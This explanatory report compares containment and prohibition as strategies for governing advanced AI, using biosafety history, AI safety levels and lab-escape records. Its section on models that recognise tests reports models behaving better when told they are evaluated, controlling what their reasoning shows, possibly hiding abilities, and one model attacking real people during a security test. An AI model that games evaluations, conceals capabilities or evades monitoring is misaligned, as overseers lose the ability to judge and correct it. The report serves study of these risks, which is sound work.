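# Containment or prohibition: two long-run strategies for governing advanced AI

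## The two strategies and where they come from

Containment and prohibition are two strategies for governing research that could cause great harm. Containment permits a dangerous line of work under safeguards that become stricter as the hazard rises. Prohibition forbids the work, or funding for it, whatever the safeguards. Supporters of either strategy may also call for a moratorium, a voluntary or imposed pause that ends on a set date or once some condition is met.

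Biologists have worked under all three for about fifty years. Since about 2023, AI companies, researchers and campaigners have argued over which of them suits the most advanced AI systems. They took much of their vocabulary from the biologists, and a good part of it dates from a 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA.

### Three models from biology

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Inside a bacterium, it can multiply along with the cell. This property let drug companies make human insulin with microbes, but it also caused alarm. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) traces the alarm to a 1971 proposal by Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who heard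 of the plan while teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, feared that the result might cause cancer in people. Berg shelved the work because he could not rule out a danger to himself and his staff, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Three years later Berg asked the rest of the field to hold back as well. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Because the pause had conditions for ending, it was a moratorium. The signatories conceded that they had few data and were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to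 the National Library of Medicine, scientists everywhere still complied.

*Trust in Science*, an article on the later call to ban the editing of heritable human genes, explains that the pause left biologists in an awkward position, because they could not find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume behind containment barriers. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a regulatory overview, gives the two principles they adopted. The first is that researchers should plan for containment when they design an experiment. The second, which sums up the containment strategy, is that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

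In the summer of 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA work in the United States, turned these principles into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and exit showers. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Congress and the states considered legislation, but no federal law passed, so the main sanction was the loss of NIH funding.

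The clearest biological example of prohibition is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. States that join it may not develop, produce or stockpile biological or toxin weapons, however securely they store them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare the treaty with Asilomar and attribute the difference to what people feared. The scientists at Asilomar worried about unknown harms from well-intentioned research, while the treaty's negotiators worried about governments spreading disease on purpose. AI raises both fears, which is one reason people who agree that it is dangerous can disagree about which model to copy.

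### A ban above the line, safeguards below it

Most working regimes combine the two strategies, as the 1976 guidelines already did. NIH forbade certain experiments for the time being, including the deliberate release of any organism carrying recombinant DNA, and attached safety conditions to the rest.

The newest example concerns gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) a new or stronger property. Much of this work is uncontroversial. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, the American Society for Microbiology credits the technique with helping vaccine and cancer research, and calls the experiments that raise safety concerns "an extremely small subset" of the field. The dispute is about those experiments, which could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread more easily.

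The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it overcome a vaccine, and that could also seriously harm society. Research that doesn't meet this definition but could potentially lead to one of those seven outcomes falls into a "potential" category, which agencies may fund once an independent board has reviewed the proposal and recommended it.

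The board's task is to make sure that research does not become the forbidden kind, officially abbreviated DGOF, not to license dangerous experiments under strict conditions. Researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan, which the definitions describe as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of DGOF" research. So a scientist who offered to do a DGOF experiment at biosafety level 4, the strictest of the four standard sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features, would still get no federal money.

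The line is less firm than this suggests. A footnote to the definition requires weighing the possible benefit to vaccines and medicines against the possible harm to society, so whether an experiment counts as dangerous depends partly on a judgement of its value. The ban also covers only federally funded work. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation, and for now it "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures.

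### A short timeline

- July 1974: Berg and ten other scientists call for a voluntary moratorium on two types of recombinant DNA experiment.
- Summer 1976: NIH issues its guidelines, and containment replaces the moratorium for most of the work.
- 1984: The US Centers for Disease Control and NIH publish the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that sets out four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, for work with dangerous microbes in general.
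- October 2014: The White House pauses new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause lasts until December 2017.
- September 2023: The AI company Anthropic publishes a scheme of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels.
- July 2026: The US government bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. The director of NIH, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls it the first explicit prohibition on such work.

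Recombinant DNA research went from a pause to containment, while gain-of-function research went from a pause to review and then to a partial ban, so biology did not move steadily from one strategy to the other over these years.

### The argument over AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has yet reached. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An AI model can therefore escape from a laboratory, as a pathogen can, by getting past the barrier meant to contain it. This could happen if someone steals or leaks the weights, or if an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, gets out of the system in which its developers meant to confine it.

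The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) addressed both cases. It was an early safety framework, an AI company's published policy saying which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It defined capability thresholds, abilities that would oblige the company to move a model to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) with stricter protection. Its stated goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe, which is containment in the full sense. The policy itself uses the word more narrowly. Its "containment risks" are those, such as theft or autonomous escape, that come from merely possessing a powerful model, and it separately lists the risks of putting a model into use.

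The policy also committed Anthropic to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the analogy to biosafety levels: the highest biosafety levels exist for pathogens that scientists already know, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. It therefore left the requirements for ASL-4 and above to be written later.

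Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who now leads Microsoft AI, is the other prominent advocate of containment. In 2023 he told the news site Axios that governments should license powerful AI systems (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he turned to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He argued that because such a system could keep improving itself, every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep containing it "constantly, in perpetuity". He added that he had met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do this, so his argument for containment also shows why it might fail. He proposes building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy.

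Advocates of prohibition start from that difficulty. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the issue, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no technical method in sight would keep humans in control of such systems, and that countries should therefore forbid their development by treaty while the necessary chips and data centres are still easy to track. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue similarly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so governments must prevent anyone from making one.

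In this debate, "prohibition" sometimes refers to what is strictly a moratorium with very demanding conditions for lifting it. In late 2025, for example, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for building it.

Some people fall between the two camps and want restraint short of a ban. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety research takes time, and that a society which cannot slow down will have no recourse if the research turns out to need more time. He therefore puts most weight on "building the brakes", meaning having the option to restrain development if stronger evidence of danger appears. He is much less sure that this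 would work between rival countries. Better algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, and an international regime could concentrate power in a few hands.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He still thinks the industry must slow down, and he proposes legislated speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

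Most of these writers have a stake in which strategy is chosen. Suleyman and Amodei run organisations that build advanced AI systems, and Miotti's organisation exists to get them restricted. The record of the two strategies is a better guide than the standing of their advocates, and we can ask three questions about both.

### Three questions

Containment fails when something escapes, and a prohibition fails when the work moves to a place, a funder or a method that the ban does not cover. The American ban of 2026 leaves at least two such gaps, privately funded work and research done purely on computers. The U.S. Government still allows the computer research, including the design of novel biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on its list of concern.

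In this report, drift means the loosening of a safety rule without new evidence that the hazard is smaller. A company that weakens a safeguard because its competitors have none is drifting. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years, as experience with the engineered organisms suggested that the dangers were minimal. If that evidence was sound, the change was learning rather than drift. Bans can drift too, through exemptions or a narrower reading of the forbidden category.

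These rules differ in how compliance is checked and enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention has no provisions for verification. Imperiale and Casadevall take comfort from the absence of any documented biological attack by one state on another in its first fifty years, but a state can break the treaty just by developing or stockpiling a weapon. The American funding ban depends first on researchers' own written declarations. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, and a violation can cost an institution its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Anthropic's promises of 2023 were less binding, because the company chose its own thresholds and no law obliged it to keep to them.

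## How work is sorted into levels of containment

Before anyone can match safeguards to a hazard, someone has to judge how dangerous the work is. Biologists usually make that judgement before an experiment starts, about an organism they can look up. AI companies make it about a model they have already at least partly built, and they have to test it to find out what it can do.

### The biosafety levels

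In the United States the standard guide is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which more than 200 specialists worked on. It is meant as advice, though some people use it as regulation. BMBL notes that no single document could list every combination of risk and safeguard, so each laboratory has to assess its own work.

The assessment starts with the organism, which biosafety specialists call the agent. NIH sorts agents into four risk groups:

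- Risk Group 1: agents that do not cause disease in healthy adults.
- Risk Group 2: agents whose disease is rarely serious, and which doctors can often prevent or treat.
- Risk Group 3: agents that cause serious or fatal disease, for which a vaccine or treatment may exist.
- Risk Group 4: agents that are likely to cause serious or fatal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment.

A risk group describes the agent, whereas a biosafety level (BSL) describes the laboratory. The numbers often match, but St. Olaf College's safety guide *Risk Groups* warns that the levels "correlate with but do not equate to" the groups. The level also depends on the planned work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised that BSL-2 was enough for routine diagnostic tests, but that growing the virus called for BSL-3.

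To choose a level, researchers consider how easily the agent infects people, how severe the disease is, how readily it spreads and where the agent comes from. They then look for hazards in their own procedures, such as spinning or shaking a sample, which can throw tiny droplets into the air, and pick a level and any extra precautions. Biosafety officers and institutional biosafety committees are among those who review the choice, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). Most of the people who classify the work therefore belong to the institution that wants to do it. Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) places the assessment and review before the research begins. During the work, the laboratory keeps checking its staff's skills and its equipment, and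 it revisits the assessment from time to time.

Each level adds to the safeguards of the one below. The safety cabinet in the table is a ventilated, partly enclosed workbench that draws air away from the worker.

| Level | Typical agents | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not make healthy adults ill | Open bench, a sink for washing hands, ordinary good practice |
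| BSL-2 | Microbes of moderate hazard, which infect mainly through cuts, splashes or swallowing | Restricted access, specific training, a safety cabinet for procedures that create droplets |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that can infect through the air and cause serious or fatal disease | A safety cabinet for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that cause life-threatening disease, can infect through the air and have no vaccine or treatment | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, filtered exhaust, a shower on leaving |

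When researchers lack the data to judge a risk, CDC and NIH advise them to be cautious. For example, a microbe that closely resembles a BSL-4 agent stays at BSL-4 until there is enough evidence to confirm or change that level.

### Where modified H5N1 belongs

H5N1, an influenza virus that mainly infects birds, shows how much these criteria leave to judgment. People seldom caught it, but by 2011 more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. It rarely spread from person to person, and antiviral drugs and some vaccines existed. It therefore fitted Risk Group 3, and American laboratories handled it at BSL-3 with extra precautions.

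In 2011 two teams, one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both teams had worked in reinforced BSL-3 laboratories, but public authorities later disagreed about which containment level the new viruses required. The Public Health Agency of Canada assigned them to its highest level, the equivalent of BSL-4. NIH kept them at BSL-3 and in 2013 added extra precautions for them to its guidelines.

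The disagreement was partly about severity. A pandemic with the death rate of the confirmed cases would be a catastrophe. But that rate leaves out untested mild infections, and none of the ferrets that caught the Rotterdam virus through the air died. It was also unclear how well results in ferrets would apply to people.

The debate was also about what the levels are for. BSL-4 is meant for agents without a vaccine or treatment, and a laboratory worker who caught H5N1 could take antiviral drugs. But if the virus spread outside the laboratory, there would not be enough drugs or vaccine for everyone who needed them. The manual has no formula for weighing manageable harm to one worker against disaster for the public. Few BSL-4 laboratories exist, so requiring that level would also have stopped most influenza researchers from studying the new viruses.

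### The original AI Safety Levels

When Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023, it defined an AI Safety Level (ASL) as a set of safety measures, like a biosafety level. But it also called a model an "ASL-3 model" if its abilities required ASL-3 measures. Anthropic therefore used one number for both the risk a model poses and the measures it requires, while biologists use separate scales for these, risk groups and biosafety levels.

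ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and it required nothing. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model at that level might give some information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic already had most of the ASL-2 safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and giving access to the weights only to staff who needed it.

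A model reached ASL-3 if it crossed either of two capability thresholds. It crossed the misuse threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model crossed the autonomy threshold if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic set at a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks.

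The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests did not count in its favour. A thief could almost certainly undo this training for less than 1% of the model's original training cost, so the thresholds covered anything the model could do after extra work costing about that much.

Anthropic promised safeguards for ASL-3 models at two stages. Before training such a model, it would secure the weights, restrict knowledge of its training methods and define the warning signs of ASL-4. Before anyone could use the model, including Anthropic's own staff, leading experts would have to spend at least dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get seriously harmful help from it. The company would also use automated systems to monitor for misuse and keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

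Anthropic's classification rules also allowed a model's level to be lowered if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. To avoid what Anthropic called a "race to the bottom", the rules did not allow a model to drop a level because other companies' models were already just as dangerous.

### Testing during training

A model becomes more capable during training, so it could cross a threshold between one test and the next. Anthropic therefore planned to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months in any case. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train the model without any improvements in method. Anthropic also planned to leave a margin by designing the tests to give a warning when the model was still about a factor of six in effective compute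 short of the threshold.

Suppose a model stays just below the warning point at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Reaching the threshold would take a sixfold increase, so the model is still short of it by a factor of about 1.5. This calculation works only if the company has put the warning point in the right place and its tests bring out everything the model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities.

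If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, the company would switch them on and continue training. If the measures were not ready, it would pause and investigate. It could resume with a better test if the first had been too cautious. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait until the safeguards were in place. For a model that had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior managers would consider deleting them.

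Anthropic was to run this whole process itself. A member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body the company had set up. Anthropic's early guess was that ASL-4 would include models that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown in the real world, or that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks. It has since revised the scheme several times.

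### Security levels for model weights

For the weights, the 2023 policy defined good security by the attackers that it would keep out. Under ASL-3, hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies should be unlikely to succeed, and states should be able to steal the weights only at significant expense. Anthropic developed these measures in consultation with researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute. In 2024 RAND published a more detailed scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, and each describes the strongest attack that a company could probably stop:

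- SL1: an amateur with a few days and up to about $1,000.
- SL2: a professional hacker with several weeks and up to about $10,000.
- SL3: a criminal group or a hostile insider, with the resources of about ten experts working for several months on up to $1 million.
- SL4: a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million.
- SL5: a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

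The original ASL-3 goal comes closest to SL3. The RAND researchers thought that no AI company could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies.

The biosafety levels have no real counterpart to RAND's scale. They deal mainly with accidents, and the CDC manual covers theft in a separate chapter on biosecurity. A company that adopts RAND's levels still has to decide which level each of its models needs, and it depends on capability tests to do so.

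### Claude Opus 4: a level chosen in doubt

Anthropic had kept all its models at ASL-2 or below until May 2025, when it had to classify Claude Opus 4. By then it had reworded the misuse threshold to cover models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

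In one of Anthropic's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not think this result settled whether the model had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May, but ruled out a need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

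The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are large files, copying them out would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice a theft.

This applied the biosafety rule for doubtful cases to a model. The rule was fairly easy to follow because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. A company that has not yet built the safeguards for the next level has a much stronger incentive to conclude that its model doesn't need them, and it also interprets the tests and pays for any safeguards needed.

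The doubt has continued at higher thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, which is the next threshold. Fable, the public version, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get the more permissive Mythos. The same model can therefore have different safeguards for different users, much as a laboratory may handle one virus at different levels for different procedures.

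### Astra: a threshold crossed

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, uses named ratings instead of numbered levels, with "Critical" ranked above "High". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, either find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026).

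In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a then unreleased model, and paused some internal development. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted before it was sure. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

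A Korean-language analysis, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), notes that OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI chose a form of tiered access for the release. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full cyber abilities.

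The requirement for safeguards during development exposes the main difference from biology, which is when the necessary level becomes known. A laboratory that orders Ebola virus knows which level it needs before the virus arrives, but OpenAI could only establish that Astra needed the stricter protection once the model was capable enough for tests to show this. By then, much of the development was over.

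The closest biological parallel to AI development is the work on modified H5N1, because the researchers set out to give the virus a property it did not yet have and had to choose their safeguards based on a forecast. AI developers are normally in this position. In 2023, Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only for internal use and without binding itself to the results. Some legislators use the amount of computing power used in training as a rough substitute for a forecast, because developers can know it in advance.

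A model's classification can also go out of date. Users and developers keep finding better ways to draw out a finished model's abilities, so Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months. If the company discovered that a released model could do more than the tests had shown, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

### Models that recognise a test

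All of these classifications rely on a model showing its abilities in tests. In 2023 Anthropic warned that a future ASL-4 model might be aware enough of its situation to conceal its abilities in some kinds of test. It has become common for models to recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives people or oversteps its instructions, rather than how capable it is. A model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without acting on the thought.

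Anthropic's own figure is lower because it counts only test transcripts in which the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company had an AI investigator examine the model's internal states during behavioural tests, and a second system then scored the findings. By that score, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so nobody outside the company can correct the test results for the effect.

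A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and the author, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. Still, the direction of the change is worrying, because the model behaved better when told it was being tested.

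These three findings concern behaviour, and none of them shows a model hiding an ability that would have put it in a higher class. They do make such hiding easier to imagine, because a model has to notice a test before it can deliberately do badly in it. Astra's working attacks prove that it can build them, whatever it believed about the situation. But a model that fails a test may be unable to do the task or may be holding back, and decisions to leave a model in a lower class depend on such failures.

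Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this check is getting weaker. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reported a substantial decline of the same kind in Astra.

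In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had tried to attack real people during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. This rule is workable, but nobody has found an equally simple one for interpreting good results from a model that suspects it is being tested.

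## Escapes from laboratories and from AI test environments

Choosing the right level of containment helps only if the barriers at that level hold. Biologists have several counts of how often laboratory barriers fail, but each count covers something different and all miss an unknown number of cases. AI companies have only recently begun to publish detailed accounts of their own containment failures, and the best documented failures date from July 2026.

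### How often laboratory barriers fail

Most of the records concern laboratory-acquired infections, which workers catch through their work. Far fewer concern escapes. The two overlap because an infected worker can carry the pathogen home.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of journals, incident databases and news reports. It covers 94 reports of infections with 51 pathogens in 309 people, eight of whom died. It also covers 16 escapes, and in 12 of them the pathogen got outside the laboratory.

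The 309 infections came from far fewer than 309 incidents. A single outbreak of *Salmonella* among students and staff of teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 American states accounts for 109 of the infections. Some later writers, including Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, mistakenly count each infection as a separate incident.

The same bacterium, a type of *Salmonella*, distorts the review's best-known finding, that procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. This category covers inadequate training, the wrong protective equipment and mishandled samples, and includes both proven and suspected errors. The *Salmonella* accounted for about 150 of the roughly 214 cases attributed to procedural errors. Without it, their share falls to about 41%, which is still more than any other cause. Needlesticks and spills each caused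 about 7% of all the infections.

About four in five of the infections came from Risk Group 2 microbes, whose diseases are rarely serious, and only three came from Risk Group 4, the most dangerous group. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that stricter rules for the higher groups reduce the number of people who could be exposed. Of the 16 escapes, however, 12 involved Risk Group 3, perhaps partly because people are more likely to report an escape when the pathogen is frightening.

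The review could count only infections reported publicly in English, Chinese or German. Americans make up 77% of the infected people, probably more because of differences in reporting than because of conditions in American laboratories. Such a search can miss many infections. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada in more than two decades, whereas *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in about six years. Most of the people affected were well educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience cannot explain all the infections.

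In a follow-up review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) extended the period by three years, to 2024, and counted 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. Three extra years can hardly explain that increase, so most of it probably comes from finding more reports. They also conclude that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the 69%.

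Many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023). Even where reporting is required, workers may stay silent for fear of blame, laboratories for fear of losing funding, and governments for fear of damaging their reputations.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, covering only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Most are accidents, but the list also includes deliberate attacks and alleged weapons tests, so the total is not a count of laboratory failures. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Many of the others became known through university records from 2003 to 2006, which a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, obtained through freedom of information requests.

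Trends in the list of accidents are hard to interpret. It has few American accidents before 2003, which Manheim and Lewis attribute mainly to missing records. They also note that research on possible bioterror agents expanded quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001, so later years may have had more accidents simply because more research was being done. They call their total a lower bound.

Some of the cases show how ordinary precautions can fail. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, while cleaning a supposedly foolproof chamber that a professor had designed for exposing animals to airborne microbes. The same chamber played a part in exposures at two other universities that year. In Australia, a researcher caught dengue from a laboratory mosquito despite wearing the proper protective equipment and apparently making no mistake.

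The most complete figures come from the United States, where the law requires laboratories to report accidents with select agents. These are pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers, has its staff vetted and accepts inspections. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. According to its summary of the year, eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth case.

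A "release" here is usually smaller than an escape. The term covers a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, even if nothing leaves the room. After the 2024 releases, laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people. Nobody fell ill, and nothing spread beyond a laboratory.

Unregistered laboratories, such as those that test samples from patients, sent in 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Staff there may handle a sample on an open bench and learn only afterwards that it contained a select agent. The safeguards fail because nobody yet knows what the sample contains, and AI developers have a similar problem with every new model.

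The programme also states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. This does not cover a University of Chicago researcher, listed by Manheim and Lewis, who died of plague in 2009, because he worked with a weakened strain that the select agent rules exempted. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that American laboratories filed 639 release reports under the programme from 2004 to 2010. Eleven described infections, none of which was fatal or passed to anyone else.

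So exposures are common, infections are much less common, and known outbreaks are rare. The risk these rates create over decades depends on how many laboratories there are and how bad the worst outbreak could be.

### Four escapes

The averages don't show the most important cases. Four of the best-known pathogen escapes since the 1970s each happened by a different route.

**Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978.** Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham Medical School, was the last person known to have caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus and apparently never went into it. The escape was discovered when she fell ill, and she died. According to Manheim and Lewis, how the virus reached her is still conjecture, so an investigation can fail to explain an escape even when it has a single known source.

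**SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–2004.** After the 2003 epidemic had ended, the SARS virus escaped from three research laboratories within nine months. In Singapore, a student caught it from a West Nile virus sample that the laboratory had accidentally contaminated. Garbuglia and colleagues list poor training, poor records and faulty equipment among the problems there. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it in a laboratory at BSL-4, the strictest level. Neither infected anyone else, though 84 people may have been exposed in Singapore and 74 in Taiwan.

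The Beijing escape, in April 2004, was worse. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught the virus, which spread into the community. Doctors did not detect the escape until the virus had reached the mother of one of the researchers. She was the first case they identified, and she died. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed. Manheim and Lewis report that the laboratory operated at BSL-2, while Garbuglia and colleagues place it at BSL-3.

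**Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007.** Two laboratories at Pirbright in southern England shared a drainage system. One treated its waste water with citric acid, which staff knew would not kill all the virus, and the system relied on a final disinfection stage further along. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the old pipes leading to that stage, and an independent review concluded that they had very probably leaked.

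The virus infected cattle on nearby farms. Its strain had been isolated in 1967 and was used to make vaccines, but it no longer circulated in the world, which pointed to Pirbright as the source. Farmers had to slaughter herds at four sites, and Britain restricted meat exports for months. Blacksell and colleagues attribute the escape to an engineering failure, which is unusual in their list, but the pipes had aged over many years and somebody could have checked them in that time.

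**Brucellosis in Lanzhou, 2019.** A factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine. Live bacteria escaped through the air in mid-2019 and infected people nearby. State media reported over 6,000 positive tests in early November 2020, and by the end of that month the city's health commission had counted 10,528.

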